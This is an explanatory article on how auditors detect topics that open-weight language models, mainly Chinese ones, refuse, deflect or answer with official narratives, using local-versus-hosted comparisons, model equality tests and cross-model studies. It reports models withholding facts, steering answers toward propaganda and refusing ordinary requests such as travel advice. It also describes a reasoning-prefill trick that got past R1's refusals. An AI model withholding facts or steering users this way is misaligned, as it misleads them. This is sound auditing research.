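# Detecting what an open-weight language model omits, without access to its training data

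## What does it mean for a language model to omit a topic?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and use it however they like. Developers usually don't release the training data, the text from which the model learned, with it. Users therefore usually can't look up what the model learned from, which is a problem when a model that answers most questions well gives vague answers or none on a few particular topics.

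In June 1989, Chinese troops killed protesters and bystanders in Beijing while moving to clear Tiananmen Square. Researchers often use this event as a test case, and a model can fail a question about it in four ways.

A language model can omit a topic by declining to discuss it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The reply began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." A model can also deflect by pointing the user to another subject. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) records such a reply from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to a question about the significance of June 4th, 1989 in Chinese history. Qwen3-8B replied that it could not provide information on the topic and offered help with history, culture or technology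 instead.

In the other two failures, the model appears to answer the question. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) includes a guide for a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. One sample answer in the guide, about Tiananmen Square in 1989, describes New Year lanterns, street performers and food stalls with fifty types of dumplings, but never mentions the protests. Another sample gives the official account, which says that a small group caused a minor disturbance and dispersed peacefully, and that foreign media made the event famous by exaggerating it.

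A refusal openly declines the request. A soft omission engages with the question but leaves out or plays down central facts, as the lantern answer does. Narrative steering replaces the contested facts with one party's approved account. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* connects narrative steering with a Chinese policy of directing public opinion, which it distinguishes from censorship that only reacts to forbidden content. Omission covers all of these behaviours, as well as deflection, and means a topic-specific failure to give relevant information. The definition is limited to topic-specific failures because a model that is vague about everything is weak in general.

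Other writers define these categories differently. García-Ferrero and colleagues count twelve behaviours as "refusal", including the one in the dumplings example. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship (refusals, error messages, stock denials) from soft censorship (selective omission). They add that an outsider often cannot tell whether anyone intended the result. The term "omission" applies whether or not anyone did.

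Real models mix these behaviours. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, collected 32 answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese from each of four models and had people read them. Qwen2.5-7B framed 94% of its answers as party propaganda, and 22% contained factual errors. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time and refused most of the rest. Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft, evaded the question in 59% of its answers. Two readers agreed on every refusal but only loosely on what counted as evasion, so refusal is the easiest behaviour to count, though it is not the most common. Within the Qwen family, narrative steering has been displacing refusal.

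### Weights, activations and training

The file that a developer publishes consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that stay the same whatever the user types. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion of them. The program combines the user's prompt with the weights in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a new list of temporary numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. The program uses the final list to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats the process.

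Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model gets nearly all of its information about the world at this stage. It can then continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training uses much smaller sets of example conversations, and ratings of the model's answers, to train it to respond helpfully and to decline certain requests, such as requests for bomb instructions. Developers can use the same techniques to make it decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

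Published weights do not reveal a model's training text, because each document changes many of the same weights and the file does not list the documents used. An auditor can sometimes get a model to recite passages that occurred often in its training data. Recitation is good evidence that a passage was in the data, but failure to recite it is very weak evidence that it was absent.

### Three places where an omission can arise

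A language model may omit a topic because the information was missing from its pretraining text, because post-training taught it not to give that information, or because a separate filter blocks it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, has requirements for all three. Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it.

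For pretraining, the standard requires providers to filter all training data and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes pornography, copyright infringement and harming the national image. A model trained only on filtered text may never have been exposed to the facts it omits. Text can also be censored before a developer collects it. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified characters, which are used on the mainland, but not when prompted in traditional ones. Web censorship had apparently left less text on those topics for the models to learn from.

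For post-training, the standard suggests fine-tuning the model on examples that annotators have labelled for safety, then testing it with a bank of risky questions. Habits the model learns this way are stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too.

A filter does not. It is a separate program that inspects the prompt or the answer and steps in, typically on the provider's server. The standard calls for keyword lists and classifiers on what users type, and its appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords with weekly updates. Western companies run filters too. When Noels and colleagues queried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its default safety filters on, it refused more often than Google's model with the adjustable filters off, and most often about political figures from the United States and other developed countries. Someone who downloads only the weights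 normally leaves the filter behind, yet DeepSeek-R1 goes on declining when people run it privately, which points to the weights. (The Chinese standard does ask for a keyword module on devices that run a model locally, so a product built on an open model can bring a filter of its own.)

### Absence and suppression

Absence means the model never learned the information or has since lost it. Suppression means the model has the information but has learned not to give it. With an external filter, the model may write the facts out in full before the filter removes them.

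Frank's tests include a fairly clear case of suppression. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The English answers show that the model had learned about these topics. The refusals also suggest suppression rather than a lack of Chinese training text on these events, which would more likely produce thin or mistaken answers.

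Most evidence is less clear. CBS News (2026), in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Taken literally, this means that the model lacks the information, but its failure to answer cannot establish that, because a model can give the same reply whether a fact is suppressed or missing. Noels and colleagues found that some of the refusals in their data were statements that the model did not know the person. Such a statement may be true. But models often invent details about people they know little about, so a model that claims ignorance only about certain politicians may have learned to respond that way.

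The distinction matters in practice because rewording a question or training the model a little further may bring out a suppressed fact, but an absent fact has to come from new text.

How far an auditor can investigate an omission depends on access. In a black-box audit, the auditor only sends prompts and studies the answers, which is possible with any chatbot. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights and activations. The auditor can record the activations while the model reads a question, or change them and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can run white-box audits only on open-weight models, because companies do not release the weights of closed ones. Neither kind of audit includes access to the training data. Frank did both kinds of work, with behavioural tests and activation measurements on nine open-weight models and direct interventions in four of them. Black-box tests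 measure the answers users will get. White-box methods can add evidence on whether the model still encodes a fact missing from its answers, though the auditor has to work out what the unlabelled activations represent.

### Why an omission is harder to find than a falsehood

To find an omission, an auditor must first decide what the answer should have contained, because every answer leaves out almost everything that is true about its subject. The auditor can check a false statement, such as one that dates the Tiananmen killings to 1979, against the record, but an omission leaves no statement to check.

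Noels and colleagues examined descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models to find which left out accusations of crimes or credit for achievements. They had no independent list of what each description should mention, so they counted a point's absence as soft censorship when at least 80% of the models mentioned it. The rule is clear and repeatable, but it rarely applied where it would have been most useful. Agreement on any crime reached 80% for only 9 of 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries. The researchers acknowledge that because most of the models were Western, the rule may overstate omissions by the others. Several of the models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers. The rule also cannot detect the omission of a fact that every model leaves out.

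An auditor can instead choose the standard outright. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it portrays the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This viewpoint is explicit, but an auditor with a different one would get different scores. A short list of well-documented facts is easier to defend, because people with opposing politics can agree on whether an answer mentions, for example, that soldiers shot civilians.

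### Legal pressure and reach

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) legally restrict what models may say. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued them on July 10, 2023, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023), and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the model through further training, which changes the weights. Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. The regulator can therefore learn about data sources that an outside auditor cannot.

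The measures cover services to the public in mainland China, and publishing weights for use abroad may not count as such a service. But a company that offers the same model at home has strong reason to train it to comply. Refusing to answer will not always be enough. The 2025 standard recommends a test bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not, and the second bank has to cover China's political system, image and history. A developer facing both has an incentive to train the model to give acceptable answers rather than refuse, which would favour narrative steering. This is an inference from the rules and is not based on evidence of what any company did.

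Some refusals closely match the regulators' concerns. Article 17 imposes security assessments on services with "the capacity for social mobilization". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refuse requests that could help people organise, even for lawful activities that support the government, far more often than requests that only express a political position. But compliance is uneven. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a recent Zhipu model, whether China violates human rights, the answer began with "Yes".

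These patterns reach many people. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, according to Fortune (2026). The hosting platform Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion this year, still the most of any open model, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Other developers build on these models, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency found that those developers struggled to remove the official narratives. Their customers may not know which model they are using.

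Developers outside China also withhold things. A model may decline to reproduce a copyrighted novel or explain how to make a weapon, and most people would defend at least some of these refusals. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, and that many of the prompts asked for something that would be harmful in any country. An audit therefore can't treat a refusal on a Chinese topic as enough to show Chinese censorship. American models are not necessarily a neutral baseline either. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to research that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

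## Is the omission in the weights or in a filter around them?

A provider's filter does not normally come with the published weights, so an auditor can look for its effects by comparing how the weights alone and the developer's service answer the same questions. In an early example, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* tested four Chinese chatbots with political questions, both on Hugging Face and on the chatbots' Chinese platforms.

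The auditor starts by downloading the version of the model that the developer says its service runs and loading it on a private machine. The auditor leaves the system prompt, a block of instructions that providers place before the user's first message, empty. The auditor then asks each question several times, because a model's wording is partly random, and starts a new conversation each time, because earlier messages can affect later answers. Next, the auditor sends the same questions, word for word and with the same settings, to the developer's service through its chat website or its API, the interface that other programs use to send requests. Both runs should include some ordinary questions to show whether the two set-ups behave alike on topics that aren't sensitive.

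| Own machine | Developer's service | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Omits | Omits | The weights are enough to produce the omission. The service may have a filter as well. |
| Answers | Omits | Something around the weights is responsible, such as a filter or a hidden system prompt, or the service runs a different model. |
| Omits | Answers | The service runs another version or adds something, such as instructions or web search, or the local set-up is faulty. |
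| Answers | Answers | These questions reveal no omission, provided the auditor checked the answers for missing facts and did not only count refusals. |

### DeepSeek-R1 without the service

Naseh and colleagues studied omissions in DeepSeek-R1's published weights. They call these "local censorship", where "local" means specific to certain models and topics, not run on a local machine. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused most of an existing list of prompts, so they assembled new ones, about 45% from Reddit, 45% from Twitter and 10% written by a language model. They kept the prompts that R1 censored and other models answered, which left 10,030 in English.

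The prompts cover topics that are politically sensitive in China, most often international affairs involving the country. But the set can't show what share of all R1's refusals is political, because the selection process excluded any request that most models decline, such as one for help with building a weapon.

R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the prompts. It answered the other 97.3% with a stock response that did not address the question. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it typically left the reasoning empty.

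These prompts had been chosen because R1 failed them, so the researchers also ran a more balanced test. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 30 new questions for each of the set's 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% on 86 of them. Its lowest rate was two thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign. When the original prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects, so a local test that relied on such tasks would have missed the problem.

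DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, in which versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama were trained on R1's output. None of them censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts, and most of those cases concerned Tiananmen. If the small models had inherited R1's censorship, they would have censored far more prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%. The researchers ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, so the host's settings may have affected that figure.

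Passing on the censorship would not have taken many examples. Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and started censoring other Chinese topics as well, while its scores on mathematics and science tests held up. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, and very few of them can have contained censored answers like these.

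### When the two runs disagree

When run locally, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, mostly ones about June 4th. Naseh and colleagues found it significantly stricter on its official website, but they give no refusal rate there and could not see how the website's restrictions work. The local figure counts only clear refusals, so the downloaded model may still leave out facts when it answers.

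Interconnected's blog post *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models* shows how easily a comparison between local and hosted models can mislead. Its author asked DeepSeek and Qwen one question about 1989 and one about Xi Jinping. Both models answered both questions when run on a laptop. On the official sites, DeepSeek declined both, while Qwen answered the 1989 question and returned an error for the Xi question. The author concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud.

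A filter around the weights is plausible for Qwen but doubtful for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek also refused the 1989 question on Nebius, an independent host with data centres in Europe. The laptop copy was DeepSeek-V2, an older model, and the hosted ones may have been newer. A newer model with the omission in its weights would explain the results just as well.

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of DeepSeek-V3 on their own servers and through DeepSeek's API. Unexpectedly, what they call "soft moderation" (evasive, partial or heavily hedged replies) was 15.2% more common on their own servers. This is a relative difference, so a rate of 20% through the API would correspond to about 23% locally.

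This is weak evidence that the API is more open about Chinese politics. The prompts also covered hate speech, sexuality and religion, and one of the classifiers counted a reply that argued against a hateful statement as moderated. The researchers sent API requests from 12 countries, added their own system prompt and left both systems on their default settings. They did not repeat questions to average out chance. Different defaults could perhaps explain a gap of this size.

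### Signs of an outside filter

Filters often leave traces in the data a service returns. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* describes an automatic layer that screens every API request and every reply. When it blocks one, the user gets an error with the code "data_inspection_failed", and the message may specify whether the input or the output caused it. In its Chinese documentation, Alibaba Cloud attributes this error to suspected sensitive content that its "Green Net" filter intercepted. DeepSeek lists "content_filter" among the reasons a reply can end. That code is good evidence that a filter acted, but not that the reason was political, since OpenAI uses the same code.

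An empty reply is harder to interpret. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, a user who requests output in JSON, a structured data format, may receive only spaces if the model writes something else. The empty reasoning R1 produces on sensitive questions can also occur without a filter.

Text that appears on screen and then vanishes is much stronger evidence, since the model has evidently written it. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for this in five chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each service each version five times. They also recorded the data passing between the services and the browser.

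In one exchange they asked Qwen who the leader of China is. The server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page displayed only a content warning. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a complete answer of which the browser showed a word or two. In such cases the model had produced the information, and the service withheld it. (Facts that appear in a model's visible reasoning but not in its final answer are a separate matter, which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined in DeepSeek with 646 prompts.)

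An auditor cannot always tell from the screen whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. When DeepSeek's filter rejected a question before it reached the model, the page did not indicate this, and the message looked like an ordinary refusal by the model. Ablove and colleagues could tell the two apart only from the recorded data.

Repeating the questions also helped. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were highly consistent in blocking the same questions at the input stage across all five runs. Output blocking was erratic. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question, only 29 recurred in every run. An output filter reacts to what the model writes, which changes from run to run, so a filter may still be the cause when a question fails only sometimes.

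These services could also search the web, which a plain local copy can't do. DeepSeek's filter blocked 73.5% of answers after a completed search and 11.7% when the service skipped the search. The questions that prompted a search may have been more sensitive, so the search itself may not have caused the difference. Still, an auditor should switch search off to compare a service fairly with a local copy.

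### How a local test can go wrong

One source of error in local runs is the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. With the wrong template, the model receives text in a format that was rare in its training and may behave oddly on every topic. Some templates also insert a default system prompt if the auditor doesn't provide one.

Templates matter even more for models that reason before answering. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary, and got full answers to 97.86% of the prompts R1 had censored. A template or host that starts the reasoning in a similar way could hide most of R1's omissions.

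Switching reasoning on or off can also change the result. SpeechMap, an open project that tests whether models will help write controversial speech, found that xAI's Grok 4.20 complied with 98.2% of requests with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off. Both runs therefore have to use the same mode.

Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to fit a large model on a smaller machine, is another possible source of error. It usually changes answers only slightly. However, the company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer sensitive questions, and a quantised copy of the retrained model, R1-1776, began refusing them again. An auditor who has tested only a quantised copy should repeat at least some of the questions at the precision the developer published.

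A tester can also mistake a distilled model for the original because people use the same name for both. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for a laptop, so a person who runs "DeepSeek-R1" on one is almost certainly using a distilled model. The distilled models censored almost none of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Someone who compared a distilled model's answers with those on DeepSeek's website would probably blame a filter for an omission that is in R1's own weights.

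Renting the model from an independent host avoids the hardware problem, but the host may add its own instructions, which can change the results considerably. xAI, which hosts its own models, changed the system prompt it was adding to users' requests after SpeechMap reported that grok-4-fast was refusing unusually often. The model's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning and from 77.9% to 97.9% without. SpeechMap also considers independent hosts of open models unreliable in quality.

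### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address at which a provider offers a model. An auditor usually has to trust the provider about which model it is. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. They compare many answers rather than single ones because the same model words its answer differently each time.

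The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the local copy and from the service, then computes

D = S(local, local) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(local, service)

Each S is the average similarity between two separate answers to the same prompt. For text, the similarity is the number of positions where both answers have the same character. Suppose two local answers match in 12 places on average, two service answers in 14, and a local answer and a service answer in 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both endpoints served the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy.

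Chance alone will make D differ a little from zero. To allow for this, the auditor pools the answers, then many times randomly splits them into two new groups and recomputes D. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

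Prompts on unrelated subjects can help an auditor tell a filter from a change in the weights. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B a small amount of extra training on computer code, and more than half the time they detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model to avoid a political topic would probably also affect its answers about unrelated subjects. A filter that acts only on sensitive material would not change those answers.

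An auditor can therefore run the test once with neutral prompts and once with sensitive ones. If the endpoints differ only on the sensitive prompts, a filter is the most likely explanation. If they differ on the neutral prompts too, the service may be using other weights, lower precision or a system prompt, and the auditor has to find out which before attributing the missing answers to a filter. Finding no difference on neutral prompts does not prove that the models are identical, since a small change may not show up in a small sample.

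## What do comparisons across models and languages show?

After tracing an omission to a model's weights, an auditor has to find out whether it is unusual. All language models fail on some questions because the event is obscure or the model is too small to have retained the details. To distinguish these failures from topic-specific ones, auditors ask many models the same questions. They treat a gap that nearly every model shares, such as failing to describe a small village protest, as an ordinary limit of language models. They examine a gap further when it appears in only one model, or only in models from one company or country.

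Comparing answers requires no access to weights, so closed models can be included. It requires at least one reference model, whose answers show what the audited model's answers could have included. The models will also differ in size, age and training text, and any of these differences could cause a gap unrelated to political sensitivity. Researchers therefore add control questions on related but less politically sensitive subjects, because a model that is simply weak on China should do badly on those too.

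### Refusal, length and accuracy

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. Each question asks the model to "tell me about" something, such as a person, an event or a law.

The researchers drew on outside sources to decide what is sensitive. In the full list that Pan and Xu published with the article, 74 questions come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government blocked individually, before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Another 57 concern events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and 14 concern events that the government censored on social media.

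Pan and Xu submitted the questions in random order in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and language-model judgements more than 90% of the time. The phrases also included "I do not know", so a genuine lack of knowledge could count as a refusal.

The researchers called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of a correct one. For Gao Yu, for example, those components were that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Where the researchers tried several temperatures (a setting for how random a model's wording is), it shows the results at the lowest temperature.

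| Model | Origin | Refused | Length without refusals, all questions | Length, less sensitive questions | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% | 337 characters | 422 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% | 425 | 602 | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 31.7% | 246 | 321 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% | 447 | 457 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 Uncensored | US | 2.8% | 328 | 331 | not scored |
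| GPT-4 | US | 2.4% | 382 | 413 | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | 318 | 322 | not scored |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 513 | 550 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 965 | 1,102 | 8.0% |

Even ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, refused more than three times as often as any American model. An auditor would therefore reach the same conclusion with any of the five American models as the reference.

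Answer length is a weaker measure. Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even with refusals excluded. From the table, the averages are 364 characters for the Chinese models and 501 for the American ones, but most of the difference comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the American average falls to 385, and ChatGLM's answers are longer than those of three of the four remaining American models.

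Ernie Bot and DeepSeek gave significantly more completely inaccurate answers than GPT-3.5, the baseline. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did not, and both did slightly better than GPT-4. BaiChuan may have done well partly because it refused so many questions, since a model that declines the most sensitive questions is left with easier ones.

Some of the inaccurate answers would mislead a reader who did not know the subject. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have invented this because it had learned little about Liu, and Pan and Xu accept that some inaccuracies arise this way. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", which is a clear case of narrative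 steering.

The researchers chose 30 of the 145 questions as controls because they judged them less sensitive. They checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each topic. On these questions, refusal rates differed much less between the Chinese and American models, and answer lengths were similar except for GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's answers averaged 602 characters on the controls and 425 on the full set, a much larger drop than GPT-4's, from 413 to 382. These results count against the explanation that the Chinese models were just less capable.

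The controls are an imperfect match for the sensitive questions, which are often more obscure. The controls include Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while the sensitive questions include a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. Obscurity alone probably doesn't explain the refusals, though, because it should have caused the American models trouble too. Some controls, such as the one on the Great Chinese Famine, are also fairly sensitive, which would make the contrast smaller.

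Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are from 2025. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the models people use now. The researchers queried the models through APIs, so a provider's filter may have produced some of the refusals. DeepSeek's 36% was measured on the service and may not hold for its published weights.

A fixed list can also miss refusals that nobody would think to test for. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao might be the reason.

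### The language of the question

Pan and Xu also put the questions in English to every model except Ernie Bot. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. A shortage of uncensored Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since American models answering in Chinese should then have behaved more like the Chinese ones. Pan and Xu consider government regulation a likely factor, though they say their study cannot establish the cause.

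The Chinese and English versions of a question were not always worded the same way. One question asks about the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another asks about internet commentators in Chinese, while its English version uses the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. Some of the difference between languages may come from the wording.

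Models don't always refuse most often in their developer's language. Noels and colleagues tested models in the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. But DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

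Language also affects the content of answers. In October 2026, Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, answered more favourably to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same language for each, and an audit in English alone will probably understate how much official framing Chinese-speaking users receive.

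### Political figures from the developer's own country

To show whether developers in different countries protect their own politicians, a study needs questions about more than one country. Noels and colleagues examined how 14 models described political figures from around the world. Seven of the models were American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. Every figure had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, which excluded the most obscure people. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name, and the researchers collected 156,486 answers.

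A judge model first compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page. It marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as descriptions that did not match the person. The researchers set the mismatched answers aside because an invented biography is not a sign that a provider wanted to hide anything.

To find soft omissions, a judge model then checked the remaining answers against lists of international crimes, human rights and the United Nations' development goals. For each item, such as genocide, it recorded whether the answer said the person had advanced it, set it back, done both or done neither. The researchers applied their 80% consensus rule to these records, and 310 figures born in developed countries other than the United States had a point about at least one crime that met it. GPT-4o left out such a point for 9% of them.

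Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship mostly suits each provider's domestic audience. The refusals support this for some models. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people from elsewhere, and the Russian models refused questions about people born in Russia most often. Many other models showed no such pattern.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out points about them that most other models mentioned. An auditor who counted only refusals would have thought it fairly open.

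The evidence from soft omissions is weaker, and the researchers call it "not clear cut". Claude, an American model, had one of the highest rates of soft omission. Each region also includes both officials and their opponents, and leaving out an accusation has a different political effect for each group. Some refusals may have come from filters outside the models. The Russian models often returned identical stock messages, which suggests that a separate program had replaced their answers.

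The 80% threshold also hides any omission shared by three or more of the 14 models, because at least 12 must mention a point for it to count. If all three Chinese models left out the same accusation, at most 11 models (79%) could mention it, so the rule would record no omission by any of them. Leaving refusals out of the count does not solve this, because three models are more than 20% of any panel with fewer than 15 members.

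This may partly explain why so few accusations against figures born in China reached the threshold. An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating the consensus only from models outside the group being tested. To test the Chinese models, the auditor would check what 80% of the other 11 mention. The result would then depend even more on Western models.

### Newer models refuse less

The models that Noels and colleagues tested date from about 2024. Ozerov's comparison for Vals AI, a company that tests language models, includes much newer ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models answered, in their own words, hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Some questions ask for facts and others for opinions or moral judgements.

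Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused, but DeepSeek's latest had a high refusal rate on political topics. The others often endorsed official Chinese positions instead, although some sharply criticised the government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash's answer on human rights referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

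Ozerov measures "pro-China lean". An answer has this lean if it portrays the Chinese government favourably, agrees with official positions and narratives, or takes the government's side on how much authority it should have. Scores run from −1, the least pro-China, to +1, the most. An answer with elements of both scores zero.

Refusals are hard to place on this scale, so readers of the results can count them as zero or +1, or leave them out. The choice can change a score greatly. Suppose a model criticises the government in 60% of its answers and refuses the other 40%. Its score is −1 if refusals are left out, −0.6 if they count as zero and −0.2 if they count as +1. Leaving refusals out makes the model look entirely critical.

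The lean score is useful for finding narrative steering that a refusal count would miss, but a pro-China lean is different from an omission. An answer can leave out central facts without taking a side, as the lantern-and-dumplings answer about Tiananmen Square does. An answer may also lean pro-China only because it agrees with an official position that happens to be true. An auditor still has to check what the answers to the factual questions leave out.

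Another recent comparison is less favourable to Chinese models. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The models gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. This is compatible with Ozerov's finding that Chinese models sometimes criticise the government, since a model can do so on some topics and repeat the official account on most others. The two comparisons used different questions and scoring rules, so comparing their figures can't show whether Chinese models are becoming more open.

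Both sets of results suggest that Pan and Xu's clearest measure, the refusal rate, has become less useful for recent Chinese models. An auditor who repeated their count on a current model might find few refusals and wrongly conclude that the omissions were gone.

### When the reference model has gaps too

All of these comparisons need a standard, and auditors of Chinese models often use American models. This works if the American models answer the questions well. If the reference model also avoids a topic, the audited model's omission will look like an ordinary limit.

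American models avoid some political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026, eight of them American and two from DeepSeek. The board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. One of the ten models was Meta's, though the board says the company had no role in the research.

The researchers compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in all ten. They made the requests in English from an Australian IP address, repeated each one five times and switched off the hosts' optional filters.

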